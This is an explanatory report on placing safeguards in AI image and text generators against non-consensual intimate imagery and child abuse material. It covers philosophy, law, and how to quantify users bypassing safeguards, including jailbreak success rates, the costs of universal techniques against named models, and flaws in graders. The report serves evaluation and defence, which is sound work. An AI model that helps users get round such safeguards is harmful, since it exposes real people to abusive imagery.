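# Where to place safeguards in AI generators when the harm occurs at generation

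## Where safeguards can sit in an image or text generator

A generative AI model produces new text, pictures, sound or video in response to a request. Companies that offer such models add safeguards meant to keep the system from producing or spreading prohibited material. That material includes sexual images of children, instructions for making weapons, and non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or intimate images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent.

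A company can put a safeguard in four places. A prompt-stage safeguard checks the user's text or uploaded image before generation starts. An in-model safeguard is a limit that developers build into the model through training. An output classifier is a separate model that checks the result and can block it before the user sees it. A distribution safeguard acts after generation, when the output may spread from person to person. NIST, the US standards institute, used a similar division in its November 2024 report on synthetic content. The report's chapter on sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate imagery covers filtering training data, inputs and outputs. For images that already exist, it covers hashing, which helps companies recognise copies, and tracking where content came from.

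An ordinary request can illustrate all four places. Suppose a user wants a birthday card for her father. She uploads a photo of him in his kitchen and asks for a picture of him on a snowy summit. She is using a hosted service, such as ChatGPT's image generator, which runs on the provider's computers, so the provider controls every check around it. The stages below come mainly from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), which describes the model's risks and the protections around it.

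### The prompt and the photo

The request first reaches a language model, the kind of program that answers questions in a chatbot. This model decides whether to call the image generator and rewrites the prompt. OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for software developers, gives the example of a request for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The language model's longer version specifies that the otter is wearing the scarf and adds that both animals are cute and friendly. For the birthday card, it might add the father's climbing clothes and the view behind him. Because the image generator receives different text from what the user typed, a check on one version can give a different result from a check on the other.

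The language model can also refuse a request by itself. OpenAI (2025) tested an earlier image generator with and without these refusals, treating them as an addition to the blocking of prompts and outputs. Developers who build their own apps can skip the chat model and call the image generator directly, as OpenAI documents in a second guide also titled *Image generation*.

Images 2.5 runs two further checks before generating a picture. In the first, a language model compares the request with OpenAI's policies, and the service refuses requests that break them. In the second, a "safety reasoning model" trained on both text and images examines everything about to enter the image generator. When a user asks to edit a photo, the system also analyses it together with the instruction to catch malicious edits, because a family photo and an instruction can each be harmless alone but produce a harmful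 image together.

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes checks on uploaded files. One is hash matching, which compares a short code computed from an image with the codes of known abuse images, so it can only detect images that someone has already identified. To find new ones, OpenAI runs a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection organisation.

A classifier is a model that sorts its input into categories rather than generating content. One example is the moderation model described in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). It takes in text and images and returns an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harmful content. The operator must choose a threshold, the score at which the system blocks something. Any threshold produces both false positives, where the classifier blocks allowed content,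 and false negatives, where it lets prohibited content through. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but adds false positives, so developers need to measure both. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) does this for a video generator, reporting how much unsafe content the checks blocked and how much harmless content they allowed.

Scale makes this trade-off harder. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (November 2026). As an illustration, if each image is one request and one request in 100,000 seeks a prohibited picture, there would be 40,000 prohibited requests a week. A hypothetical check that catches 98 percent of them and wrongly blocks one harmless request in 1,000 would stop 39,200 prohibited requests and miss 800. It would also block about 4 million harmless requests, so about 99 percent of its blocks would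 be mistakes. A provider could miss fewer prohibited requests by blocking at a lower score, but it would then turn away even more people like the woman with the birthday card.

At the prompt stage, the provider can check what the user says she wants and perhaps why she wants it. The provider also has the earlier turns of the conversation, which a check may need to make sense of the latest one. "Now make it look realistic", a follow-up request in OpenAI's developer guide, means little without the picture that came before it. The user may also say that the man in the kitchen is her father and that he would like to appear in the card, but nothing at this stage confirms either claim.

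### What the model has learned

If no check blocks the request, the image model produces a picture. The picture depends on the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training program sets these numbers by adjusting them little by little as it works through the training data, the examples the model learns from. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o image generation* explains that the company trained an earlier image model on online images and text, from which the model learned how pictures relate to language and to one another. A model trained this way can draw a snowy summit because its training data included many pictures of mountains with words about them.

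Developers can limit what a model learns by leaving material out of the training data. For Images 2.5, OpenAI filtered the data to reduce personal information and used classifiers to prevent or reduce the use of harmful material, including sexual content involving minors. Developers can also train a model further once it can draw. Images 2.0, the April 2026 predecessor, has a "thinking mode" that reasons about a request before drawing. According to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for that version, the company trained this mode to turn prohibited requests into safe pictures.

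Both kinds of limit are in place before any request arrives, and they affect what the model can draw and how it tends to respond. The weights contain no information about who is making a particular request or what that person plans to do with the result. In an editing service, the model also does not need to have learned the father's face from its training data, since his daughter supplied it with the request. Removing personal information from the training data may make it harder to produce a likeness from a name alone, but it does little to protect a private person whose photo the user already has.

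An in-model safeguard is part of the model's weights, which matters a great deal outside hosted services. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. A person who runs such a model on a home computer can avoid the developer's prompt and output checks, because these are separate programs that the user decides whether to install. The in-model safeguard comes with the download and stays in place at least until someone changes the weights.

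### The finished picture

After generation, the service has an image that the user has not yet seen. In Images 2.5, the safety reasoning model that checked the inputs then checks this final image, and the service withholds it if the model finds a violation.

An output classifier checks the generated image itself, which no earlier check can do. Image models sometimes misread a request or add things nobody asked for, so an innocent-looking prompt can produce a harmful image. An alarming prompt can also lead to a harmless drawing. The classifier can deal with both cases, but when it blocks an image, the provider has already used the computing time and the user has waited for nothing. Complex prompts can take up to two minutes, according to OpenAI's developer documentation.

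According to the same documentation, when OpenAI blocks a request from a developer's app, it can use the error message to identify the stage of the block ("input" or "output") and a broad category such as harassment or violence. OpenAI does not disclose the classifier's internal labels or scores. Developers can also choose a less restrictive filter than the default, so two apps that use the same image model may allow different content.

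Even a perfect view of a picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented. An image of a man on a summit looks the same whether he is delighted with it or asked his daughter not to make it. This hardly matters for a birthday card, but for intimate images of adults, consent separates a permissible picture from an abusive one. A service can take consent into account at this stage only if it has collected it beforehand. OpenAI tried a version of this with Sora 2, which at its launch in September 2025 blocked videos of real people unless they were users who had opted in through a feature called cameo, which let them control the use of their likeness. Such a rule also blocks many harmless videos, including one of a father who has no account but would have been happy to appear.

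### Display, storage and publication

The birthday card now appears on the user's screen. If she is using another company's app, OpenAI returns the picture to that app as data that the app can save as an ordinary file. The provider can no longer prevent the user from seeing the image. Any later safeguard can only affect copies of it or what the user does next.

Some of these measures stay with the picture after it is generated. OpenAI attaches C2PA metadata, which records a file's origin in a format many companies share. It also adds SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind that is embedded in the image itself. Both can help later viewers find out that the picture came from an AI system, so a relative who wonders whether the father really climbed the mountain could in principle check. Neither shows whether the father agreed to the picture.

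Other measures depend on records the provider keeps. For biological misuse, such as attempts to obtain diagrams that would help someone make a toxin, OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers who look at conversations afterward. It sometimes suspends accounts that show a continuing pattern of misuse. A suspension can prevent further prohibited images, but it comes too late to stop the ones that prompted the review.

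Publication is the last step, and it often happens outside the generator, by email or on a social network that the provider does not run. Sometimes the generator itself makes sharing easy. SiliconANGLE reported that Images 2.5 lets users share their prompts along with their pictures so that friends can build on the idea. A provider has more options when it also runs the platform where the content is published. The Sora app launched with a social feed, which OpenAI filtered. Users could report videos in the app, and OpenAI removed content or penalised users when it found violations.

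OpenAI said it needed these measures in addition to its checks on prompts and videos because some misuse depends on context, and judging it requires more information. Much of that information becomes available at distribution, when a moderator can find out who is looking at a picture and what caption came with it. Most importantly, the person in the picture can object. The father may dislike the card and ask his daughter to delete it, and a victim of non-consensual intimate imagery can tell a platform that she never agreed to it. But she can complain only after the image exists and she has learned of it.

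### Chatbots, and the question of timing

Text generators have the same four places for a safeguard, but the output check works differently because a chatbot usually displays its answer while the model is still writing it. A provider that wants to check the whole answer first has to make the user wait. It can instead check the text as it is written and cut it off when it finds a problem, but the user may already have read the harmful part. OpenAI runs live text-based systems to guard against biological risk, and it compared its image monitor's performance with theirs. Image services can have a milder version of the same problem. OpenAI lets developers show users one to three partial images before the final one is ready, so a check of only the final image would come after the user had seen a draft.

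Timing would make no difference to the woman with the birthday card, because her request is harmless at every stage. It matters if the photo shows a classmate and the request is for a sexual image. Part of the damage is then harm through spread, which arises or grows as the picture reaches more people, and a distribution safeguard can still reduce it. Another part may be harm at generation, which is complete when the picture is made or first shown, even if nobody shares it. Which of the four places still helps if the harm is done once the output exists?

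## When harm is complete at generation

Harm at generation is the harm an output does even if nobody except the person who requested it ever sees it. Any further harm comes from its spread. A single image can cause both kinds. If a student makes a sexual image of a classmate and sends it around their school, deleting every copy would limit her humiliation but would not undo the wrong of making it.

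Researchers who study nonconsensual sexual images often count creating them as abuse in itself. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of AI-made sexual images on the social network X, uses the term "image-based sexual abuse" for creating nude or sexual images of someone without consent as well as for distributing them.

### Four moments

Harm could begin at any of four moments. The earliest is after a computer has produced the output but before anyone has seen it, when an output classifier can still withhold it.

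Next, the user sees the picture, which is usually also stored. The app may keep a copy in the user's history, and the user may save another on a phone. Storage adds dangers because the user can return to the picture, a partner can find it, and a thief can leak it. The last moment is publication, which includes sending the picture to a single friend.

### Six test cases

The easiest case is a false news picture, which does harm through spread. If a man generates a photo of a flood in a dry city, he knows it is false, so it deceives nobody until someone else sees it. A label or quick removal can still prevent much of the harm.

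When a chatbot message encourages self-harm, the person reading it is the person at risk. A message that a classifier withholds can't influence anyone. If a user in crisis reads it, a few sentences may be enough to do harm, and neither a watermark nor a takedown helps that user. What the user does next may depend on many other things, so the harm is "complete" only in the sense that it requires no further step from the system and no other audience.

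Sexual images of real adults are harder to classify. Suppose a man uploads a colleague's holiday photo, generates a nude image of her, looks at it alone and tells nobody. She never finds out, so she feels no distress, and her reputation doesn't suffer. If there is any harm here, it must lie in making the image, and "harm" has to include a wrong done to someone who never feels its effects. Philosophers disagree about whether such a wrong exists.

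The harm is much easier to recognise if she discovers the image. According to MPR News' *Minnesota poised to become first in the nation with AI nudification ban* (2026), one man used AI to make fake nude images of 80 women in Minnesota. One of the women, Kelley, knew many of the others. The experience led her and two other victims to support a bill against nudification technology.

A victim's distress in a case like this starts when she discovers the image, perhaps months after generation, but it doesn't depend on publication. She may be upset that an acquaintance made the image at all, or afraid that he will send it to someone. If he never posted it, a platform that removes posts would have had nothing to remove. When choosing a safeguard, it therefore makes sense to group her distress with harm at generation, since the surest way to prevent it was to stop the image from reaching him.

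Suppose the man makes the same request and the model computes the nude image, but an output classifier blocks it before he can see or save it. Most people would probably say that the safeguard worked, which assumes that the harm starts when someone sees the image. At least one philosophical theory places the wrong earlier, in the use of the woman's face. Even on that theory, the block prevents the viewing, the saved file and any later leak.

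Much depends on whether an AI-generated sexual image of a child shows a real child. If an offender makes the image from a photo of a real child, that child is a victim as soon as the image exists. Benn argues in *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent* (2025) that children cannot consent to such an image and their parents cannot consent for them. Offenders do use real children in this way. *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown*, from the IWF, a hotline that works against such imagery online, describes offenders discussing hidden cameras as a source of footage that they could turn into AI abuse videos. The IWF also reported a more than 260-fold increase in AI-generated abuse videos.

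If the child is invented, the picture depicts no real child who could be wronged, and the case against it rests on its effects. An offender might use the picture to groom a child, or it might encourage him to commit abuse. Both harms require a further step after generation, but they can occur without the picture being published. Real children may still have a claim, because the model may have learned from their photos. Benn leaves open how weak that connection can become before they lose their claim.

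### Does a private image wrong its subject?

A deepfake is a realistic synthetic image, video or recording of a real person. John Danaher wrote on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2020) that people who hear about deepfake pornography often intuitively disapprove of its creation. Philosophers have tried to find out whether creating it is wrong in itself by removing every other reason for complaint. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, discusses a thought experiment from earlier in the debate. A woman posts ordinary pictures of herself online, and a man uses them to make a pornographic deepfake. His technology guarantees that she can never find out and that he can never show it to anyone else.

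Benn argues that he wrongs her anyway, starting from the premise that making a sexual image of someone requires that person's consent, separately from any consent to sex. A landlord who secretly films a couple having sex in a rented flat wrongs them, even though they consented to the sex. Consent also explains why many people accept pornography that performers choose to make and sell online but condemn deepfake pornography made without consent, a pattern Räsänen observes in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn* (2026).

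The next premise concerns what makes an image an image *of* someone. Benn says it can either look like her, so that people can identify her, or come from a photograph of her. A blurry photo of a woman from the neck down is still a photo of her, even if she could not recognise herself in it.

Benn then argues that editing does not break the connection. Victorian studios routinely removed wrinkles and slimmed waists, and phones can now apply a filter before the user takes the picture. This leaves no sharp line between a photograph, which requires consent if it is sexual, and an edited photograph, which supposedly does not. The connection can eventually become too weak, for example if someone uses the colour of a single pixel from a photo for a different person's skin.

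The last premise is that new content or a new setting can turn an innocent picture into pornography. Under the definition Benn adopts, material is pornography if most of its intended audience can reasonably be expected to use it as such. A bikini photo can be innocent in a family album and become pornographic on a hard-core website. Merging someone's face into explicit footage has the same effect. So the man in the thought experiment needed the woman's consent, and he wronged her by going ahead without it. The number of people who see the result is not part of any premise.

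A critic is most likely to attack the premise about consent. The landlord's camera intrudes on something that really happened, but Benn accepts that a deepfake made from public photos involves no actual violation of privacy, because the intimate scene is invented. The critic can then fairly ask why consent should matter so much when nobody has exposed anything.

The critic can also argue from harm. The image doesn't affect the woman's feelings, reputation or safety, so if an act is wrong only when it harms someone, the man has done nothing wrong. Kirkpatrick agrees that the image may cause no harm but denies that an act must cause harm to be wrong. Some acts, which philosophers call bare wrongings, wrong people without making their lives any worse. A trespasser who walks through your house and damages nothing has still wronged you. So has someone who forges your signature on a cheque for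 exactly the amount you owe him, even if he dies before he can cash it.

According to Kirkpatrick, the trespasser and the forger make a decision that was yours to make. Your interest in deciding who may enter your home and who may act in your name matters even when the outcome is harmless. The woman likewise has an interest in deciding whether someone may use her face and body as raw material for a new performance. Kirkpatrick also considers the view that deepfake pornography is wrong because it contributes to the oppression of women. He thinks this explains much about real cases but cannot be the whole explanation, since a rich and powerful man would have the same complaint.

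If the woman has this authority, a critic may ask why people can have sexual fantasies about her without her consent, since a private deepfake might seem to be a fantasy with technical help. Kirkpatrick replies that a fantasy stays in the mind, while the maker of a deepfake processes data about a real person and creates an object outside the mind. Ordinary pictures raise a related problem, because a hobbyist can paint a celebrity from a photo without permission and a customer can show a hairdresser a picture of a stranger. For Kirkpatrick, the painter *depicts* the celebrity through his own skill and perception, whereas a deepfake *simulates* her.

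This distinction seems too narrow. If a skilled painter produced a photorealistic nude of his neighbour, she could object to it for much the same reasons as to a deepfake, although no algorithm was involved. Benn's account may deal with this case better, because it can extend to wholly synthetic images that are meant to make someone identifiable. It also covers non-sexual images. Benn thinks that people may have reason to object when others use their image in an advertisement or a fake political speech. On this view, even a political deepfake that stays on a laptop might wrong the politician, which some readers will find implausible.

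Kirkpatrick concedes that people who see a private deepfake as an extension of fantasy may not change their minds, and he calls the result a stalemate. Other philosophers he cites doubt that it is inherently wrong to make such an image and guard it carefully.

This disagreement matters less than it might seem for companies that run generators, because no ordinary service can provide the guarantee in the thought experiment. Users can save pictures or photograph the screen, and those copies can spread when a phone is lost, an account is hacked or a couple breaks up. The man who makes a nude image of his colleague therefore exposes her to a risk she never accepted, even if nobody ever finds the file. That risk is a good reason to stop the image before he sees it, whether or not bare wrongings exist.

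The theories have different implications for an image that a classifier blocks. If the wrong lies in using the woman's face as raw material, it is complete once the model has computed the image, and only an earlier safeguard could have prevented it. Benn's definition of pornography depends on an intended audience, so it is less clear that an image destroyed unseen counts. In practice, blocking the image protects the woman about as well as refusing the prompt would have, so an output classifier that works deserves nearly as much credit as a prompt-stage safeguard.

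### What people think of making and sharing

Few surveys ask about making and sharing separately. *Violation of my body* (2024) surveyed 315 people in the United States about hypothetical deepfakes of themselves, created without their consent. Respondents strongly opposed creating such deepfakes and opposed sharing them even more, especially if they showed a sexual act. Some were more accepting of people seeking out such content. The sample was small, but the answers suggest that people see creation as a serious matter and sharing as an additional one.

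A survey of American teenagers also separates making AI pornography from sharing it. Fowler, in *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know*, reports that it used a nationally representative sample of 1,314 teenagers aged 13 to 17. According to Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of technology, 18 percent had made AI pornography or knew someone who had, and 25 percent had shared it or knew someone who had. Neither number measures how many teenagers did these things, because one notorious incident could lead dozens of students at a school to say they know someone who did. Eleven percent of boys and 4 percent of girls said they had made it themselves.

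Eighty-two percent of the teenagers who had seen AI-generated pornography thought that creating it without consent should be illegal, but 23 percent considered AI nudes less harmful than real ones "because no one gets hurt". This reason is close to the critic's objection to Benn and Kirkpatrick, although these teenagers may have meant only that nobody had to undress for a camera.

Other surveys are less informative about private creation. *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes* (Desroches, Hull and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales. About a quarter accepted or felt neutral about viewing, creating, sharing or selling sexual deepfakes without the subject's consent. The published summary gives one figure for all four acts, so we can't tell from it how many people object to sharing sexual deepfakes but tolerate creating them. Although 92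 percent of respondents agreed that sexual deepfakes are harmful, most thought other crimes, such as phone theft, were worse.

Henry, Beard and Berryessa (2024), in *Attitudes Towards and Knowledge of Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery in 10 Countries*, surveyed more than 16,000 people and found that 2.2 percent reported being victims and 1.8 percent reported behaviour that made them perpetrators. The number of victims could be higher, because people can't report images that were made of them and kept hidden.

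### Laws on publication and possession

Some laws apply only once somebody distributes an image. BOOM, an Indian news site, reported that Australia amended its criminal code in 2024 so that the offence of distributing sexual material without consent explicitly covers AI-generated pornography. DT Next's *Moral Harm* notes that the law does not clearly prohibit private creation and use. In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 also concerns publication.

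A law against possession applies even if the owner never shares the image, and in the United States such laws face constitutional limits. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man merely for having obscene films at home. The Court treats sexual images of real children differently. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), which Benn quotes, the Court described this material as "intrinsically related to the sexual abuse of children". In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court allowed states to punish people for possessing such images at home.

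Computer-generated images complicated this exception, because an offender can make them without abusing a child. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down a federal ban on images that merely appeared to show minors. The challengers had not contested a separate provision on altered pictures of identifiable children. According to Benn, US law still covers such pictures, so it restricts sexual images made from a real child's photo more than sexual images of an invented child.

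None of these cases concerned an AI-generated sexual image of a real adult that someone made and kept at home. A prosecutor could argue that such an image, unlike the films in *Stanley*, wrongs an identifiable person who did not consent to it. The defendant could reply that the state is punishing him for what he looks at in private. The court would then face something close to the philosophers' question of whether a private image wrongs its subject.

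### Laws on making images and offering tools

England and Wales now punish creation itself. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a person commits an offence by intentionally creating a "purported intimate image" of another adult without that adult's consent and without a reasonable belief in consent. The image must appear to be a photograph or film, which would seem to exclude an ordinary oil painting but perhaps not a photorealistic one. The law therefore applies according to how the image looks, rather than how someone made it, which is Kirkpatrick's criterion.

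The Ministry of Justice (2026) brought this offence and a second one, requesting such an image, into force on February 6, 2026. DLA Piper's *How the law is catching up with AI 'deepfakes'* (2026) explains that requesting is a crime even if nobody produces the image. A man could commit an offence by asking for a nude image of his colleague even if the service blocked the result. It may be harder to decide whether he also "created" an image that existed briefly on the provider's computers, but the requesting offence makes that question less important.

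Minnesota's law instead targets whoever offers the tool. Since August 1, 2026, the owner of a website, app or other service must not let users nudify images with it or do it for them, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *New law bans access to nudification technology*. The operator is liable even if the user never publishes or saves the image. The person in the image can sue. Operators also risk civil penalties of up to $500,000 per violation, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*. Texas and California have also passed laws aimed at operators.

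Because Minnesota's law regulates the service, the state does not have to punish people for what they keep at home. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, has sued to stop the law, alleging that it violates the First Amendment rights of the company and its users, but the law was in effect on August 4, according to MPR News' *Despite lawsuit, Minnesota's nudification law is in effect* (2026). The Minnesota Legislature (2026) specified that the law does not change Section 230, the US statute that shields online services from liability as the publisher of information provided by others.

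The UK government also announced in December 2025 that it planned to ban nudification tools. In the European Union, a ban began to apply on December 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The law firm Cooley says the EU ban covers AI systems that generate realistic sexual or intimate material of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. It applies to providers whose systems are intended to generate such material, but it can also apply to providers when such output is reasonably foreseeable.

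That second possibility could matter to image generators that aren't marketed as nudification apps. Under the provisional agreement of May 2026, the ban covered placing a system on the market "without reasonable safety measures" to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). A provider that relied only on removing published images would have trouble meeting that standard, because removal does not prevent anyone from creating them. A provider with a prompt-stage safeguard or an output classifier would have a better case, but how much better would depend on how easily users could bypass it.

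## What counts as bypassing a safeguard

A user bypasses a safeguard by obtaining a prohibited output despite it. Companies and researchers often report bypasses as a single success rate, which can mix three different failures. Suppose a man wants a nude image made from his colleague's holiday photo. He might upload the photo to a hosted image editor, ask for the image and get it. If the editor refuses, he might reword the request until one version works, perhaps on the fortieth try. Or he might download an open-weight model and either alter it or run it without the checks that normally run beside it.

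When a plain request succeeds, the safeguard is probably missing or badly configured, and the provider can discover this with a few tests. Repeated requests can succeed when a safeguard exists but sometimes makes mistakes. A persistent user may also be skilled at wording requests, which raises their chance of success on each try but doesn't change the system. Once a user alters the system itself, the provider's refusal rate is almost useless for judging what that user can do.

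Safeguards that fail on a plain request probably expose the most people, because getting past them takes no effort. Persistence and alteration matter more when one success completes the harm, because removing the image later can't make up for it, whereas removing a fake flood photo largely can. The man needs only one success, and his earlier failures don't reduce the harm it causes. If he alters a model once, he can then make images of anyone without a provider noticing.

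### The security game

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) describes misuse as a security game. The idea comes from cryptography, where researchers measure a system's security by the probability that an adversary wins a precisely defined game against it.

In each round of the game, the adversary first adapts the model or leaves it unchanged. He then draws a prompt from a range he has chosen, along with the random noise from which an image model starts. The model generates an image, and he wins if a labelling rule finds that it has the properties he wants. For the man with the holiday photo, the rule would have to check both that the image is sexual and that it shows his colleague. If he also insists on a photorealistic image, the game becomes harder to win.

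A plain request takes one round with an unaltered model, and persistent requests take many. A user who alters the system does so in the first step.

Ideally, no adversary could ever bypass a safeguard, but nobody can prove this about current image models or test every possible prompt, so Creţu and colleagues estimate how long a particular adversary would need. They multiply the time per attempt by the number of attempts needed, then add the time to adapt the model. A developer can then require the total to exceed some limit, such as 20 years. To secure an open-weight model, the developer would have to make adapting it about as much work as training a model from scratch. For a model that users can only prompt, the number of attempts needed has to be very large.

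### From one try to many

Let r be the probability that one try succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − r. If the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the others, all n of them fail with probability (1 − r)^n. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − r)^n.

To find the attempts needed for a chosen probability a, we require this expression to be at least a, which means that (1 − r)^n must be at most 1 − a. We then take logarithms and divide by ln(1 − r). This number is negative, so the inequality changes direction:

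n ≥ ln(1 − a) / ln(1 − r).

The number of attempts needed is the smallest whole number that satisfies this. With r = 1 percent, an even chance of at least one success requires ln(0.5) / ln(0.99) = 68.97, rounded up to 69 tries. A 95 percent chance requires ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.07, rounded up to 299. 100 tries give only a 63 percent chance, even though one try in 100 succeeds on average.

| Chance of success per try | Tries for an even chance | Tries for a 95 percent chance |
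|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 7 | 29 |
| 1 percent | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.01 percent | 6,932 | 29,956 |

When r is small, a user needs about 3/r tries for a 95 percent chance of getting through at least once, so a safeguard that lets through a tenth as many requests makes the user try about ten times as many times. How much protection this gives depends on the time per try. At ten seconds each, 299 tries take about 50 minutes and 29,956 take three and a half days. At that speed, a developer who wanted the safeguard to last 20 years would need to reduce r to about one in 21 million.

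Most users would give up long before that. A teenager acting on impulse may stop after three refusals, so even a weak safeguard could prevent many images of classmates. Creţu and colleagues warn against expecting the same of people who seek child sexual abuse material. These people already break the law, may share costs with one another, and may regard several days of computing as less risky than obtaining real abuse images.

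### When the formula misleads

The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that no try affects another. Neither assumption is quite true of real services. If a filter always gives the same answer to the same input, repeating a blocked request will never work. A user who learns from refusals can improve his chances as he goes. In the experiments by Creţu and colleagues, an automated search that used earlier results to improve its prompt needed fewer tries than random draws from a fixed list.

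Some requests are also much easier to get past a safeguard than others. Suppose one request in ten succeeds on 10 percent of tries and the other nine never succeed. The average r is 1 percent, so the formula predicts that 299 tries at a request will produce a success 95 percent of the time. But the easy request would almost certainly succeed and the others never would, so the true success rate across requests is about 10 percent. Someone who wants the easy one, meanwhile, needs only 29 tries for a 95 percent chance. An average r therefore overstates the danger across all requests and understates it for the easiest ones, which a determined user will end up finding. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) addresses this by giving each request its own probability of success and using a few tries per request to estimate how much these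 probabilities vary. It uses that estimate to predict the success rate over many more tries.

A provider can limit n, the number of tries, by suspending accounts. It may close the man's account before his 69th try, though he may be able to open another.

Sharing a bypass reduces the attempts other users need. Someone may need 299 tries to find a wording that defeats the safeguard on most requests, but if they post it on a forum, the next user may need only one or two. The number of attempts needed then measures the effort a whole community must make to find a bypass. The advantage may not last, because providers can block a wording once it circulates widely.

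### Effort and cost

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, estimated what it costs to find a reusable bypass of this kind. It covers chatbots and requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, so its prices don't carry over to intimate images. The researchers tried 1,000 randomly assembled techniques and 500 assembled by experts on four of the leading models as of July 2026. They called a technique "universal" if it worked on more than 75 percent of attempts in at least one of five areas of misuse.

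Random search found 63 universal techniques against xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an average cost of about $58 and $278 per technique, respectively. Neither random search nor the expert method found any against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. About 6 percent of the random techniques were universal against Grok, compared with 77 percent of the expert ones. For Gemini, the shares were about 2 percent and 46 percent. The value of r therefore depends on the adversary as well as the safeguard, and results from unskilled adversaries may be a poor guide to how a safeguard performs against skilled ones.

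A complete lack of successes also does not show that r is zero. If 0.3 percent of all possible techniques worked, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none that worked about 5 percent of the time. Timm and colleagues therefore give a minimum cost for the two models that resisted every technique and do not claim that those models are secure. They also excluded attacks that adapt to a model's responses. These attacks can be more powerful but often cost more.

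*Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of AI agents, measures effort by the time to the first success. The attacker's budget is a limited number of strategies, with a limited number of turns for each. The study borrows from survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment, to plot how many attacks have succeeded by each point in the budget. A single success rate would be the same for two safeguards that both failed in half of the tests, even if one failed almost immediately and the other lasted until the last few turns.

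### What goes into a reported rate

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attacks on safeguards succeed less often than before but still relatively often, and there is little evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses. Existing rates are hard to compare because testers make different choices.

A safeguard's score can depend on the test set. Creţu and colleagues ran the same detector on two collections, and it found 93.9 percent of the images of children in one and 87.3 percent in the other. The choice of prompts can also affect the score. A test made up mostly of blunt requests will probably make a safeguard look strong, because those are the easiest to recognise.

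Testers also have to decide what counts as unsafe. In the experiments by Creţu and colleagues, raters scored their confidence that an image showed the target from −3 to 3, and the researchers counted every score of 1 or more as a win. If they had required a 3, r could only have stayed the same or fallen, even with identical images. For intimate images of real people, testers must decide how closely a picture has to resemble someone. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) found in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* that existing guidance does not settle this, and that automated measures of similarity can differ from human judgments.

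Large tests often use another AI model as the grader, and its mistakes can distort a low rate of unsafe outputs. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are unsafe. A grader that recognises 80 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the safe outputs will report 80 + 99 = 179 unsafe outputs, or 1.8 percent instead of 1 percent. More than half of the flagged outputs would be false alarms, and the number of attempts needed for a 95 percent chance of at least one unsafe output would appear to be 166 instead of 299. The reported rate can also be too low. If a provider grades its service with the same classifier that blocks outputs, the grader will miss every unsafe image that the safeguard missed, and the reported rate will be close to zero. People need to check at least a sample of the outputs, as Timm and colleagues did when they compared their automated grader with human labels.

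Even an accurate bypass rate can mislead if the tester doesn't also report over-refusal. A service that refuses everything has an r of zero but is useless. The detectors that Creţu and colleagues compared show a less extreme trade-off. On the same collection, the most sensitive detector found 93.9 percent of the images with children but also flagged 35.0 percent of the images without any. Another found 87.9 percent and wrongly flagged 10.9 percent. If a company published only the detection rates, the first detector would look clearly better, although it made more than three times as many false alarms. The bypass and over-refusal rates should come from the same version of the safeguard at the same threshold. Otherwise a company could measure bypassing with a strict setting and over-refusal with a lenient one.

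### Legal limits on testing

The most direct way to test a safeguard against child sexual abuse material is to prompt the model for it, which is often a crime. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain that this is illegal in the United States, so developers either test harmless substitutes or don't test at all. Hotlines that receive reports of abuse images may store them and use them to train detectors, but may not generate new ones. Of the groups the paper compares, only law enforcement may do that, and police might lack the money or technical expertise to assess AI models. Developers also have no public benchmark for comparing their detectors.

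Creţu and colleagues used a child wearing glasses as their substitute. A model can produce such a picture by combining two things it has learned separately, and it might produce abuse imagery the same way without having seen any. But the resulting r could be wrong in either direction. Abuse imagery is more complex, so a model that can add glasses to a child may still fail to produce it. Mai and colleagues point out that offenders may also customise models in ways a substitute does not simulate, which would make a safeguard look stronger in the test than it is.

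Testing is easier for intimate images of adults, because testers can use photos of consenting volunteers. A model that will undress a volunteer in a photo would probably do the same to someone who never agreed.

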